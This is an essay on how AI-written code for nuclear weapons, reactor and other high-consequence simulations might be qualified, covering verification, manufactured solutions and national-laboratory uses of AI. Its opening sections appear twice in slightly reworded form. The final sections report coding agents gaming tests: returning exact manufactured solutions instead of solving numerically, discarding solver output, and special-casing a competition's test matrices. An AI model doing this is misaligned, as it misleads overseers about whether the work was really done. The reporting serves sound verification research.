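# Assurance standards for AI-written code in high-consequence scientific simulation

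## Simulations behind safety and weapons decisions, and the AI now writing code for them

A simulation code is software that predicts how a system behaves by approximately solving the equations of a physical model. Governments and engineering firms use such codes to judge whether an ageing nuclear warhead would still work, whether a reactor's fuel would stay cool after a pipe break, whether a spacecraft would survive re-entry and whether a large structure would stand. They act on these predictions, often because staging the real event would be too dangerous, too expensive or against policy.

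Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write some of the code used in scientific computing. "AI-written code" here means source code, translated code, input files and tests that come mainly from a language model, whether or not a person edits them afterwards. An assurance standard is a set of rules for deciding when the evidence for software is good enough for the software's intended use. Existing standards were developed for code written by people, and it is not obvious what they should require when a model writes the code.

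### From physics to a decision

*Codes Opener* (Gibson, 2025) describes how Jimmy Fung, who directs the Integrated Physics Codes programme at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, explains the subject with a mug of coffee. Working out how long heat takes to pass through the mug's wall alone is enough to show the steps.

The physical model is a simplified description of what matters: heat flows from hot to cold, faster where the temperature changes more steeply. As an equation, that becomes

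∂T/∂t = α ∂²T/∂x²

where T is temperature, t is time, x is depth into the wall, and α measures how readily heat spreads through the material. A computer cannot track the temperature at infinitely many points. So the physicist discretises the equation, which means cutting the wall into thin slices of width Δx and time into short steps of length Δt, and replacing the calculus with arithmetic on neighbouring slices:

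new Tᵢ = Tᵢ + r (Tᵢ₊₁ − 2Tᵢ + Tᵢ₋₁), with r = αΔt/Δx²

The code is a program that applies this line over and over. The input file supplies the wall thickness, material, starting temperatures and slice width. A run is one execution of the code on one input file. It produces a prediction, in this case how many seconds until the outside gets too hot to hold. Someone at the mug factory uses that prediction to decide whether the mug needs a handle.

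Weapons codes follow the same steps but include far more physics. Each code combines many models, and Gibson reports that a single simulation can take months on a supercomputer.

The main worry with any simulation code, whoever or whatever wrote it, is a silent error, a mistake that leaves the program running and its output plausible. Some mistakes are easy to spot, because if r rises above one half, the computed temperatures swing wildly. But suppose r is small and a coding mistake doubles it. The temperatures stay smooth and the wall still warms from the inside outwards, while the heat crosses it in half the true time. A mistake in the input file can be just as hard to notice. If someone enters 2 millimetres for a 4-millimetre wall, the heat crosses four times too fast, because the crossing time grows with the square of the thickness.

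Engineers have separate names for the checks that might catch one:

- **Code verification** is checking that the software solves its stated equations correctly, for instance on a case with a known exact answer.
- **Solution verification** is estimating the numerical error in one particular calculation, for instance by halving the slices and seeing how far the answer moves.
- **Validation** is comparing predictions with experiments, here a thermometer on a real mug, to judge how well the model represents reality for a given use.
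- **Uncertainty quantification** is estimating how far a prediction could be off, and from which sources, such as a poorly known α.

None of these works automatically. If both faces of the wall stay at fixed temperatures, the exact long-run answer is a straight line from hot to cold. That answer is convenient for a verification test, but the code with the doubled r still passes, because r drops out of the arithmetic once the temperatures stop changing.

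How much checking a simulation needs depends on its intended use, the specific question or decision for which someone will rely on it. Credibility is how far the collected evidence justifies that reliance. Qualification is the formal acceptance of a code, or of a tool that makes code, for a stated use. In slides from Sandia National Laboratories, the engineering laboratory of the US weapons complex, the evidence needed depends on the decision maker's question and on the risk if the decision is wrong. This is the graded approach, which requires more evidence and more control as the consequences of an error grow. At the upper end, it usually includes independent review, a check by someone who did not do the work.

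### Why so much rests on the predictions

The United States declared a moratorium on full-scale nuclear testing in 1992, after more than 1,000 tests. Until then, a designer who doubted a calculation could, in principle, check it with a test. Since then, the three weapons laboratories (Los Alamos, Sandia, and Lawrence Livermore) have had to vouch for the stockpile without such tests. They work for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for the warheads.

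The Advanced Simulation and Computing (ASC) programme grew out of that problem. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Advanced Simulation and Computing*, its purpose is to predict the performance, safety and reliability of nuclear weapons and to certify, without testing, that they function. One branch of the programme builds the codes, and another, for verification and validation, has to show that the answers are mathematically credible and reflect physical reality. Sandia's share includes a suite of engineering codes called Sierra. Sandia National Laboratories' *Integrated Codes* gives the goal as predicting how weapons and their components behave in various environments.

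Confidence in these codes comes from two kinds of data. The first is the record of past nuclear tests. Charlie Nakhleh, who heads weapons physics at Los Alamos, told Gibson that a simulation matching that record earns a very high degree of confidence. Legacy codes are older codes that people trust because they have been used and compared with such data for years. The second kind comes from new experiments that stop short of a nuclear test, at places such as Livermore's National Ignition Facility, which fires 192 laser beams at a tiny fusion target. Bob Webster, deputy director for weapons at Los Alamos, described the reasoning to Gibson as deductive. Scientists validate models in separate experiments, then combine them on a supercomputer and work out the consequences.

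That reasoning depends heavily on the software. Experiments can test the pieces, but no new full-scale test can check how the code combines them. An error in how two sound models exchange data could go undetected in every experiment on either model alone.

Civil reactor safety also depends on simulation, because nobody can break a main coolant pipe in a full-size working power plant to see what happens. A company that wants a licence calculates the outcome instead. The long-standing US criterion is that the calculated temperature of the metal tubes around the fuel must stay below 2,200 °F (about 1,200 °C) after such a break. An error in the code could therefore make an unsafe cooling system look safe, or force a plant to run below the power it could safely produce. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, also has its own calculations run as a cross-check, called confirmatory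 analysis. Oak Ridge National Laboratory has worked with the regulator on these for more than 50 years. Weapons codes have no comparable outside licensing body with a public docket, which is one reason there is less public evidence about them.

### Three ways in for AI-written code

**New source code.** Argonne National Laboratory's *Using generative AI for scientific coding* summarises a July 2025 webinar in which two researchers at the laboratory, near Chicago, described their own attempts. Anshu Dubey had an astrophysics code in which moving particles and a fixed mesh of cells exchange data so that the code can compute densities and forces. The usual method of passing that data between neighbouring blocks of the mesh works well only when all the cells are the same size. Over several rounds, Dubey worked with a language model to produce a new communication algorithm for meshes with cells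 of different sizes. Writing clear prompts took careful thought about the design, but Dubey found a prompt easier to debug than the code it produced. A mistake in such a routine could lose or double-count mass at the edge of a block while the simulation kept running.

Dubey worked prompt by prompt, but newer tools need less prompting. Organisers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory have told students that a chatbot is mainly for conversation, while a coding agent can inspect files, write and edit code, and run programs. A coding agent can keep revising its own work over many steps without a person reading each one. Idaho National Laboratory, a centre of US reactor research, has trialled such agents.

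**Translation of older code.** Los Alamos has tens of millions of lines of code in Fortran, a 1950s language that fewer and fewer programmers know. *Translate Fortran to C++ with AI and RAG* (Dickman, 2025) describes a 20-person team there, led by Dan O'Malley, that wants to show language models can translate some of this code into C++, which runs better on modern machines. The team gives the model a piece of Fortran with a skilled human translation, and one such example often greatly improves the model's own translations. The early trials used only 1,000 to 1,200 lines. A companion study from the same laboratory, *LLM-Assisted Translation of Legacy FORTRAN Codes to C++* (Ranasinghe, Jones and colleagues, 2025), observes that nobody had thoroughly measured how well language models translate legacy code.

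Using AI to translate an existing simulation is riskier than it looks. The physics is already there, but the years of comparison with data were done on the old program. At Argonne National Laboratory, Akash Dhruv tried to use AI to translate a particle-physics simulation from Fortran to C++. The first snippets had correct syntax, but that was not enough. Argonne concluded that language models were not yet reliable enough to work on their own. That conclusion dates from mid-2025 and was based on four models, the best of which was of the GPT-4 generation, so it is weak evidence about the coding agents of late 2026.

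**Input files and scripts.** Here the model writes the instructions for using the simulation code and doesn't change the code itself. Nuclear Engineering International describes a demonstration at Livermore that used a language model with extra training on the manuals of a physics code called MARBL. Given a hand-drawn sketch of a fusion fuel capsule and a request in plain English, the model produced a complete input file, which physicists call a deck, and then ran thousands of variations.

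MARBL's input decks are written in Lua, a programming language, so they are software, though people tend to think of input files as settings. The mug example shows how much damage a single wrong number in a deck can do. Code verification doesn't catch such errors, because even a perfectly verified code will solve the wrong problem if the deck describes it.

### What the laboratories have said in public

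Public accounts of "AI in the weapons programme" treat four different uses of AI as one: writing code, running simulations that people wrote, suggesting designs, and replacing the solver with a learned model. A learned model is a statistical model trained on the results of many runs, and it predicts the result of a new run in a fraction of the time. Only the first use produces AI-written code, and a laboratory could make extensive use of the other three without changing any of its physics software.

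The programme's own strategy is mostly about the last job. *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Deterrence Strategy* (Ahrens, Debardeleben and colleagues, 2023), written for ASC with contributors from all three weapons laboratories and NNSA, covers the life of a warhead from the discovery of materials through design and manufacture to surveillance of the finished weapon. For design, it describes learned models that are up to a thousand times faster than direct simulation, with limited loss of accuracy. For manufacture, it proposes automatic screening of parts for defects, and for surveillance, models that process technical documents and help trace the cause of a fault. Writing simulation source code is not among these uses. I would not read a policy into the omission, since coding agents were barely usable in 2023.

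## Simulations behind safety and weapons decisions, and the AI now writing code for them

A simulation code is software that predicts how a system behaves by approximately solving the equations of a physical model. Governments and engineering firms use such codes to judge whether an ageing nuclear warhead would still work, whether a reactor's fuel would stay cool after a pipe break, whether a spacecraft would survive re-entry and whether a large structure would stand. They act on these predictions, often because testing the real event would be too dangerous, too expensive or against policy.

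Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write some of the code used in scientific computing. "AI-written code" here means source code, translated code, input files and tests that come mainly from a language model, even if a person edits them later. An assurance standard is a set of rules for deciding when the evidence for a piece of software is good enough for its intended use. Existing standards were developed around human programmers, and it is not obvious what they should require when a model writes the code.

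### From physics to a decision

Gibson (2025), in *Codes Opener*, describes how Jimmy Fung, director of the Integrated Physics Codes programme at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, explains the subject with a mug of coffee. The question of how long heat takes to pass through the mug's wall is enough to show the steps.

The physical model is a simplified description of what matters: heat flows from hot to cold, faster where the temperature changes more steeply. As an equation, that becomes

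∂T/∂t = α ∂²T/∂x²

where T is temperature, t is time, x is depth into the wall, and α measures how readily heat spreads through the material. A computer cannot track the temperature at infinitely many points. So the physicist discretises the equation, which means cutting the wall into thin slices of width Δx and time into short steps of length Δt, and replacing the calculus with arithmetic on neighbouring slices:

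new Tᵢ = Tᵢ + r (Tᵢ₊₁ − 2Tᵢ + Tᵢ₋₁), with r = αΔt/Δx²

The code is a program that applies this line repeatedly. The input file gives details such as the wall's thickness, its material and the starting temperatures. A run is one execution of the code on one input file. It produces a prediction, such as how many seconds it takes for the outside to get too hot to hold, and someone at the mug factory uses that to decide whether the mug needs a handle.

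Weapons codes follow the same steps but include far more physics. Each code combines many models, and a single simulation can take months on a supercomputer.

Some mistakes are easy to spot. If r rises above one half, for example, the computed temperatures swing wildly. Others are silent errors, which leave the program running and its output plausible. If r is small and a coding mistake doubles it, the temperatures stay smooth and the wall warms from the inside outwards as it should, but the heat gets across in half the true time. A mistake in the input file can be just as hard to see. Entering 2 millimetres for a 4-millimetre wall makes the heat cross four times too fast, because the crossing time grows with the square of the thickness.

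Engineers have separate names for the checks that might catch one:

- Code verification is checking that the software solves its stated equations correctly, for instance on a case with a known exact answer.
- Solution verification is estimating the numerical error in one particular calculation, for instance by halving the slices and seeing how far the answer moves.
- Validation is comparing predictions with experiments, here a thermometer on a real mug, to judge how well the model represents reality for a given use.
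- Uncertainty quantification is estimating how far a prediction could be off, and from which sources, such as a poorly known α.

A verification test can also miss an error. If both faces of the wall stay at fixed temperatures, the exact long-run temperature profile is a straight line from hot to cold, which makes an attractive test. The code with the doubled r passes it because r drops out of the arithmetic once the temperatures stop changing.

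How much checking a simulation needs depends on its intended use, the specific question or decision for which someone will rely on it. Credibility is how far the collected evidence justifies that reliance. Qualification is the formal acceptance of a code, or of a tool that makes code, for a stated use. In slides from Sandia National Laboratories, the engineering laboratory of the US weapons complex, the evidence needed depends on the decision maker's question and on the risk if the decision turns out wrong. This is called the graded approach, in which evidence and control increase with the consequences of an error. For the most serious decisions, it usually includes independent review, a check by someone who did not do the work.

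### Why so much rests on the predictions

The United States declared a moratorium on full-scale nuclear testing in 1992, after more than 1,000 tests. Until then, a designer who doubted a calculation could, in principle, check it with a test. The three weapons laboratories (Los Alamos, Sandia, and Lawrence Livermore) now have to vouch for the stockpile without full-scale tests. They work for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that maintains the warheads.

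The Advanced Simulation and Computing (ASC) programme grew out of that problem. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Advanced Simulation and Computing*, its purpose is to predict the performance, safety and reliability of nuclear weapons and to certify, without testing, that they work. One branch of the programme builds the codes, and another, for verification and validation, has to show that the answers are mathematically credible and reflect physical reality. Sandia National Laboratories' share includes Sierra, a suite of engineering codes. The goal, according to the laboratory's *Integrated Codes*, is to predict how weapons and their components behave in various environments.

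Confidence in these codes rests partly on the archive of old tests. Charlie Nakhleh, who heads weapons physics at Los Alamos, told Gibson that a simulation matching the historical test database earns a very high degree of confidence. Legacy codes are older codes that people trust because of years of use and comparison with data. The rest of the confidence comes from new experiments that stop short of a nuclear test, at places such as Livermore's National Ignition Facility, which fires 192 laser beams at a tiny fusion target. Bob Webster, the deputy director for weapons at Los Alamos, described the reasoning to Gibson as deductive. Scientists validate models in separate experiments, then combine them on a supercomputer and work out the consequences.

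Experiments can test the individual models, but no new full-scale test can check how the code combines them, so much depends on the code being correct. If two sound models exchange data incorrectly, experiments on either model alone could all miss the error.

Civil reactor safety also relies on simulation. A company applying for a licence calculates what would happen if a main coolant pipe broke, because nobody can test this in a working power plant. The long-standing US criterion is that the calculated temperature of the metal tubes around the fuel must stay below 2,200 °F, about 1,200 °C, after such a break. An error in the code could make an inadequate cooling system look safe. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, also runs its own calculations as a cross-check, called confirmatory analysis, and Oak Ridge National Laboratory has worked with it on these for more than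 50 years. Weapons codes have no comparable outside licensing body, which is one reason there is less public evidence about them.

### Three ways in for AI-written code

*Using generative AI for scientific coding*, from Argonne National Laboratory, summarises a July 2025 webinar in which two of the laboratory's researchers described their attempts to write new code with language models. Anshu Dubey's astrophysics code computes densities and forces by exchanging data between particles and a mesh of cells. The simple method of passing that data works well on a uniform mesh but poorly on more complex ones. Dubey worked with a language model over repeated rounds to produce a new communication algorithm for the complex meshes. Writing clear prompts took careful thought about the design, but Dubey found a prompt easier to debug than the code it produced. A mistake in a routine like this could lose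 or double-count mass where two blocks of the mesh meet, without stopping the simulation.

Newer tools need less supervision. Organisers of a student clinic at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory explained that a chatbot is mainly for conversation, while a coding agent can inspect files, write and edit code, and run programs. An agent can keep revising its own work over many steps without a person reading each one. Idaho National Laboratory, a centre of US reactor research, has run a trial of such agents.

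AI is also being used to translate older code. Los Alamos has tens of millions of lines in Fortran, a language that dates from the 1950s. In *Translate Fortran to C++ with AI and RAG*, Dickman (2025) reports on a 20-person team there, led by Dan O'Malley, that wants to show language models can translate some of it into C++, which runs better on modern machines. The team gives the model a piece of Fortran with a skilled human translation, and one such example often greatly improves the model's own translations. The early trials used only 1,000 to 1,200 lines. In *LLM-Assisted Translation of Legacy FORTRAN Codes to C++*, Ranasinghe, Jones and colleagues (2025), from the same laboratory, started from the observation that nobody had thoroughly measured how well this works on legacy code.

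When AI translates an existing simulation, the years of comparison with data apply only to the old program. Translation is therefore riskier than it looks, even though the physics is already written. When Akash Dhruv at Argonne tried to move a particle-physics simulation from Fortran to C++, the first AI-generated snippets had correct syntax, but that was not enough. The Argonne researchers concluded that language models were not yet reliable enough to work on their own. They reached that conclusion in mid-2025, and GPT-4 was the best of the four models they tried, so it is weak evidence about the coding agents of late 2026.

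The last way AI-written material can enter a simulation is through the input file, or a script that prepares one. The model writes instructions for running the simulation code without changing the code itself. Nuclear Engineering International describes a demonstration at Livermore that used a language model with extra training on the internal documentation of a physics code called MARBL. Given a hand-drawn sketch of a fusion fuel capsule and a request in plain English, the model produced a complete input file, which physicists call a deck, and then ran thousands of simulations to explore variations.

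MARBL's input decks are written in the programming language Lua, so they are software, although people tend to think of input files as settings. The mug example shows how much damage a single wrong number can do. Code verification doesn't protect against this, because even a perfectly verified code will solve the wrong problem if the deck describes the wrong problem.

### What the laboratories have said in public

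Public accounts of AI in the weapons programme conflate four uses: writing code, running simulations that people wrote, suggesting designs, and providing a learned model to use in place of the solver. A learned model is a statistical model trained on the results of many runs, which estimates the result of a new run in a fraction of the time. A laboratory could do a great deal of the last three without changing its physics software.

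The programme's own strategy, *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Deterrence Strategy* (Ahrens, Debardeleben and colleagues, 2023), was written for ASC with contributors from NNSA and all three weapons laboratories, and is mostly about learned models. It covers the life of a warhead, from the discovery of materials to the surveillance of finished weapons. For design, it describes learned models up to a thousand times faster than direct simulation, with limited loss of accuracy. For manufacture, it proposes automatic screening of parts for defects, and for surveillance, models that process technical documents and help trace the cause of a fault. It does not list writing simulation code as a use, but this is probably not a policy, since coding agents were barely usable in 2023. The strategy also contains a caution that would apply to AI-written code: until researchers have worked out how to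 establish trust in AI methods, high-consequence decisions call for restricting AI to validated solutions or keeping a human in the loop.

*Multi-Agent Design Assistant for the Simulation of Inertial Fusion Energy* (Shachar, Sterbentz and colleagues, 2025) describes MADA, a Livermore system that uses several language-model agents to design fuel capsules for fusion power. A planning agent takes the user's request. A simulation agent changes the parameters in a MARBL input deck, and sometimes the deck itself. A job management agent sends the runs to the supercomputer. The results of about 3,000 runs train Professor, a learned model that predicts the whole course of an implosion from the thicknesses of the capsule's layers. A design agent then examines images from Professor, assesses what went well, and picks the next designs to try.

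In the published example, MADA tried 20 designs a round, and by the ninth round all of them lay above the calculated threshold for ignition. Professor, a learned model, scored those designs, so the result is an estimate of what a simulation would give and has not been tested by experiment. Shachar and colleagues also acknowledge that a conventional optimiser would have managed the task. Their decision to give each agent a fixed set of tools matters more for the question of AI-written code than the score does. They chose this over "unbounded code generation" because it made the system more reliable. MADA therefore writes input files, runs simulations, suggests designs and replaces a solver, but it does not write the solver. The project receives ASC funding, and Nuclear Engineering International lists weapons certification among the fields where similar agents could be used next.

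The public work closest to the source code of weapons simulations is being done by people, according to the published account. *Translating knowledge* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Los Alamos is adapting its weapons codes to new supercomputers. Most of the codes were written for machines with ordinary central processors, but Livermore's El Capitan gets most of its power from graphics processors, which need different instructions. Los Alamos scientists are rewriting the codes with Kokkos, a Sandia tool that lets one program run on different kinds of processor. Gibson mentions AI only as a prospect, citing Fung's comment that the modernised codes will make it possible to explore AI in "codes and code development".

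The weapons laboratories already have access to AI models that can write code. In May 2025 OpenAI staff, with an armed escort, brought the weights of its o3 model to Los Alamos in locked briefcases, as Joshua Keating recounts in Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. That August the laboratory moved the host machine, Venado, onto a classified network for weapons research, and scientists from all three weapons laboratories use it. Los Alamos National Laboratory has put the uses of OpenAI models across the national laboratories in the hundreds, but it is unclear how many involve programming. Gary Grider, who runs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Keating: "I hope to hell we can get out of the code business." He was expressing a hope and did not specify which codes he meant.

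In June, NNSA (2026) announced Aires Tide as the first demonstration of the Genesis Mission, a White House initiative to link the national laboratories' supercomputers with AI. Aires Tide is a 3D-printed cone, 11 feet tall at full size, that measures the heat and vibration a warhead would encounter on its way to a target. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Aires Tide, a new concept for fast-tracked flight tests*, AI tools designed the internal shape and structure, including where the sensors go. Daniel Turner, Sandia's lead on the project, says in SIGNAL Media's *Turning the Tide in AI Mechanical Engineering* that the team connected the AI to its existing simulation tools, and that the AI ran the models, compared the results and offered the engineers a range of options. NNSA's administrator, Williams (2026), writes in *This Is Not Your Father’s Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle* that the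 AI was a commercial frontier model, and insists that it supports human decision-makers and never replaces their accountability.

The AI in Aires Tide ran simulations and suggested designs. It may well have written input files, since running a model usually takes one, but no account mentions it writing a solver. NNSA says the project was seven times faster than traditional manufacturing, while Sandia's figures, five months against about two years, work out to about five times faster. The vehicle is a demonstrator and is not meant for production. In May 2026 the team dropped two smaller versions from 32,000 feet and collected measurements from real flight. A warhead's nuclear performance can't be tested this way, which limits how much Aires Tide can show about AI in stockpile work.

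No public statement found so far, including these, identifies AI-written source in any code that the laboratories use to assess the stockpile. The Washington Times (2025) reported that David Beck, then the nominee to run NNSA's defence programmes, likewise told senators in October 2025 that the agency uses AI for materials discovery, design optimisation and advanced manufacturing. In SIGNAL Media's *The LLNL Recruits Emerging Technologies for Nuclear Missile Modernization*, Brad Wallin, who leads the weapons programme at Livermore, described exploring AI on El Capitan as something "we're just jumping into now". NNSA's latest budget request or the Department of Energy's inventory of its AI uses may give a fuller answer, but classified work might leave no public trace.

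### Four views on qualifying the code

The laboratories have old code to rewrite and models able to help, so the rules for accepting the result matter before the first public case appears. There are four main views of what those rules should be:

1. Test the simulation, whoever wrote the code: if verification, validation and uncertainty quantification support the prediction for its intended use, authorship is beside the point.
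2. Control the development process and keep a human answerable: AI may write code, provided that it goes through the same reviews, records and approvals as any other and a named person takes responsibility for it.
3. Keep AI out of critical code until its use is justified: the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to bring the tool in, and until they meet it, AI stays with work where an error would do little harm.
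4. Require proof or exact checks of what the code computes: since tests sample only some cases, AI-written code should come with a mathematical guarantee, or an exact comparison against a trusted result, wherever one is possible.

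## First view: test the simulation, whoever wrote the code

A wrong term in an equation gives a wrong answer whether a person or a language model typed it. People who hold the first view would therefore judge code by evidence about its behaviour, and would put AI-written code through the same verification, validation and uncertainty quantification as any other code. Knowing who wrote the code might suggest where to look for mistakes, but it can't show that there are none.

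Patrick Roache, a specialist in computational fluid dynamics, took a strong version of this position long before language models could write code. Roache (1998) argued in *Verification of Codes and Calculations* that code verification should treat the program as a black box. He considered reading the source neither necessary nor sufficient, because a reviewer can read it "interminably" and still not know whether it is right. He argued that if the error shrinks at the designed rate as the mesh gets finer, only very strange coding could be hiding a serious mistake.

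Roache's preferred test was first used on machine-written code. In the mid-1980s, Roache and a colleague, Steinberg, used a symbolic algebra program called MACSYMA to write about 1,800 lines of dense Fortran, which Roache described as the product of "artificial intelligence methods". They could not realistically check the code by reading it, so they tested it. MACSYMA followed fixed algebraic rules, so its mistakes would not resemble a language model's, but Roache and Steinberg had much the same problem as people reviewing a language model's code.

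In the system described in *A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation* (Yang, 2026), one AI agent writes and runs the simulation. Another, the Judge, checks that the problem has a stable solution, that the numerical method converges on it and that the error stays within a stated bound. The checks are the same whichever model wrote the code. On 72 problems that 12 outside scientists supplied from their own research, the success rate was 53% without the Judge and 89% with it. The error bound holds only if the written specification of the problem, which a language model also produces, is right.

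Specialists in numerical linear algebra, the matrix arithmetic inside most simulation codes, are also moving toward this view. *How to grade the accuracy of the BLAS* (2026), by Demmel and co-authors, sets out accuracy tests for a standard family of matrix routines and states what the tests assume about the provider, "AI or human". The *Report of the 2025 Workshop on Next-Generation Ecosystems for Scientific Computing* (2025) calls for testing AI-generated code against analytical solutions wherever these are known.

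The weapons laboratories' published methods mostly don't address who writes the code. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory describes verification, validation and uncertainty quantification for its weapons codes without mentioning who or what writes them. Rider, Witkowski and Mousseau also leave authorship out of *Uncertainty quantification's role in modeling and simulation planning*, which starts from the physics that matters for the intended use and works through the same activities. This omission is weak grounds for treating AI-written code as permitted, since the people who developed these methods had little reason to consider any author but a person.

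In practice, trust in simulation code has also depended on reputation. *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (Fountoulakis, Melnichenko and colleagues, 2026) says that expert authorship and review have been the main assurance for numerical software for more than five decades. *The Scientific Method and Computational Science*, a set of Sandia slides by Rider, says that a legacy code's solutions are the starting definition of "good". The first view therefore relies on tests more than people usually have, so it matters a great deal how well those tests can detect errors.

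### Testing against a known answer

The simplest test of a code is a problem with a known exact answer, but problems with textbook answers tend to be too simple to test every part of the code. *The Method of Manufactured Solutions for Code Verification* (Roache, 2019) mentions early commercial fluid dynamics codes whose claims of accuracy rested on cases such as steady flow through a straight pipe. In that flow, the terms that describe moving fluid carrying its own momentum are zero, so a mistake in them doesn't affect the result. The straight-line temperature profile in the mug wall has the same weakness.

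The method of manufactured solutions avoids this by starting from the answer and working back to a problem that has it. For the mug's heat equation, the steps are:

1. Choose a smooth function to be the answer. One that Roache uses is U = A + sin(x − Ct), where A and C are constants. It doesn't have to look like anything a mug would do.
2. Put U into the heat equation. The two sides won't balance, and the amount left over is Q = ∂U/∂t − α ∂²U/∂x², which works out as −C cos(x − Ct) + α sin(x − Ct).
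3. Add Q to the code as an artificial source of heat, and take the starting and boundary temperatures from U. The exact solution of this altered problem is U.
4. Run the code on a series of finer and finer meshes, and measure how far each result is from U.

Roache works through the Burgers equation, a simple model of fluid flow, which adds the term (A + sin(x − Ct)) cos(x − Ct) to Q. For a production code the expression gets very long, but a symbolic algebra program can derive it and write it out as source code.

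The mug code with the doubled coefficient passed the straight-line test but fails this one. Because U changes with time, the coefficient no longer drops out. The program solves the equation with 2α in place of α, and U does not satisfy that equation. The error therefore levels off above zero, however thin the slices become.

Other mistakes are less obvious because the program still converges on the right answer, only too slowly. To find them, the tester needs the order of accuracy. For a small mesh spacing h, the error is roughly proportional to hᵖ, where p is the order. Numerical analysts can usually work out what p ought to be from the design of the method. The observed order comes from the errors on two meshes:

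p = log(e₁/e₂) / log(r)

Here e₁ is the error on the coarse mesh, e₂ is the error on the fine mesh, and r is the coarse spacing divided by the fine spacing. This r is unrelated to the r in the mug code.

Suppose the design is second order and the error on the coarse mesh is 0.040. Halving the spacing reduces the error to 0.010, so p = log 4 / log 2 = 2, as designed. Suppose someone then introduces a mistake, and halving the spacing only reduces the error to 0.020. Then p = log 2 / log 2 = 1, and something in the code is first order. Both versions had an error of 0.040 on the coarse mesh, so you could not have told them apart from a single comparison on that mesh. After five halvings, the correct version would have an error of about 0.00004 and the faulty one about 0.00125, 32 times larger.

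In Roache's experience, the method catches small mistakes that newcomers often expect it to miss. In one commercial groundwater code, a first-order error in a single corner cell reduced the entire solution to first order. *Manufactured Solutions for the Method-of-Moments Implementation of the Electric-Field Integral Equation* (2020) reports a similar result for electromagnetics, from tests with four deliberate mistakes in the calculation. With one of them, the program still converged on the right answer, but only at first order, and the slow convergence revealed the mistake.

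A test can show a lower order of accuracy than expected even when the code is correct. Roache describes a radiation transport code that one-dimensional analysis had predicted would be third-order accurate in every quantity. Tests in several dimensions showed second order for some quantities, so the prediction was wrong. The test itself can also contain a mistake. Another team's first round of results was spoiled because its algebra software had written the constants in the source term in single precision, about seven significant digits, while the rest of the program carried about sixteen.

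The 2025 workshop report also recommends metamorphic testing, which needs no exact answer because it checks a relation between two runs. If the mug wall is twice as thick, for instance, the heat should take four times as long to cross it. This helps check AI-written code for problems that nobody can solve exactly, but it is weaker than comparison with an exact answer. The mug code with the doubled coefficient passes, because both of its times are wrong by the same factor.

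### The Sandia sabotage study

*Code Verification by the Method of Manufactured Solutions* (Salari and Knupp, 2000) reports a blind trial of the method at Sandia. Salari had developed and verified a full fluid dynamics code with many options, which solved the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard equations of fluid flow. Knupp deliberately introduced mistakes into the code, and Salari then tried to find them with manufactured solutions.

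The trial had 21 cases, one of them a placebo with no mistake. Ten contained coding mistakes that would make the answers less accurate, and by Roache's account Salari detected all ten, along with several less serious mistakes. Some of the remaining cases involved problems outside the solver, such as a wrong time step or an error in processing the results.

Several mistakes did escape detection. Roache calls them formal mistakes, meaning that they do not affect the order of convergence. Manufactured solutions can't reveal, for example, a mistake that makes an iterative routine take longer to reach the same answer. Roache does not count this as a failure of code verification, since the prediction is just as accurate. That seems fair for a safety decision, although the extra computer time may be expensive.

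The result is impressive, but the sample is small. A method that missed one serious mistake in four would still find ten out of ten about 6% of the time. A person also thought up the planted mistakes, and language models may make different ones. Nobody seems to have repeated the blind trial with those.

Careful testing could also miss some mistakes. According to Roache's 1998 paper, the harder problems come from combinations of options and from code that switches between methods depending on the flow. A manufactured solution tests only the parts of the program that it activates. One kind of Fortran mistake, a missing declaration, gives correct results as long as certain parameters are whole numbers, so tests that use only whole numbers won't catch it.

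Thorough testing is therefore a lot of work. Roache imagines a code with 100 combinations of options that need separate tests. Testing each combination on ten simplified textbook problems would take 1,000 mesh-refinement studies, but one good manufactured solution could cut the number to 100. William Rider, the Sandia researcher, has objected that manufactured solutions place a heavy burden on development teams and that the source terms are prone to error. Roache acknowledges the burden but thinks the traditional methods are more error-prone.

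AI can both reduce and add to the work of verification. *Large language models for partial differential equation workflows* (2026), a review, describes an agent that writes the code for manufactured solutions and runs the convergence studies. But there may be far more programs to check. *A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods* (2026) points out that users of an established library share the work of verifying it, whereas each AI-generated simulation is unique and needs its own verification. A laboratory that used a coding agent to extend one long-lived code would have less to verify than one that generated a new program for every question.

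### When the author can see the test

Roache's black-box approach assumes that the programmers and testers want the equations solved. Roache thought it ridiculous to expect code builders not to verify their own code, and was willing to trust their results if they presented them in full, since "fraud is not usually the issue". A coding agent told to make a test pass may do so without solving the equations.

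Tests that use manufactured solutions are particularly easy to game, because anyone who can work backwards from the source term Q to the solution U can recover the answer. Linghu and Wang (2026), in *Unmasking shortcut solutions of coding agents on partial differential equations*, gave a coding agent running GPT-5.2 a set of 290 tasks, based mostly on manufactured solutions, and let it try each one five times. Of the 1,162 programs that passed, 125 returned the exact solution instead of a numerical one. Five of those 125 ran a solver and then discarded its result.

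This is less of a problem for the method than it appears, because a proper convergence study would have shown at once that something was odd about the 125 programs. Their relative errors were below 10⁻¹⁴, little more than rounding error, whereas a real solver on a finite mesh has a larger error that shrinks as the mesh gets finer. Linghu and Wang's benchmark checked only whether the output was close enough. When they changed the prompt to forbid the shortcut, every program that passed solved the equation numerically. They also found that rerunning a program on changed data shows whether it solves the equation or returns a stored answer.

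Fountoulakis and colleagues found a related problem in a public competition held in the summer of 2026. Entrants wrote fast routines for QR factorisation, which splits a matrix into two factors that are easier to compute with. Fountoulakis and colleagues ran each of the five top-ranked routines, all of which had passed the competition's tests, on 1,050 new cases from the organisers' own generator. All five failed at least once. The winner, which was 107 times faster than the standard routine, failed 155 times, while the standard routine passed every case. Four of the five contained special code that recognised the generator's matrices. One checked a few matrices in a batch and, if they matched a known pattern, processed only 768 of the 1,024 columns.

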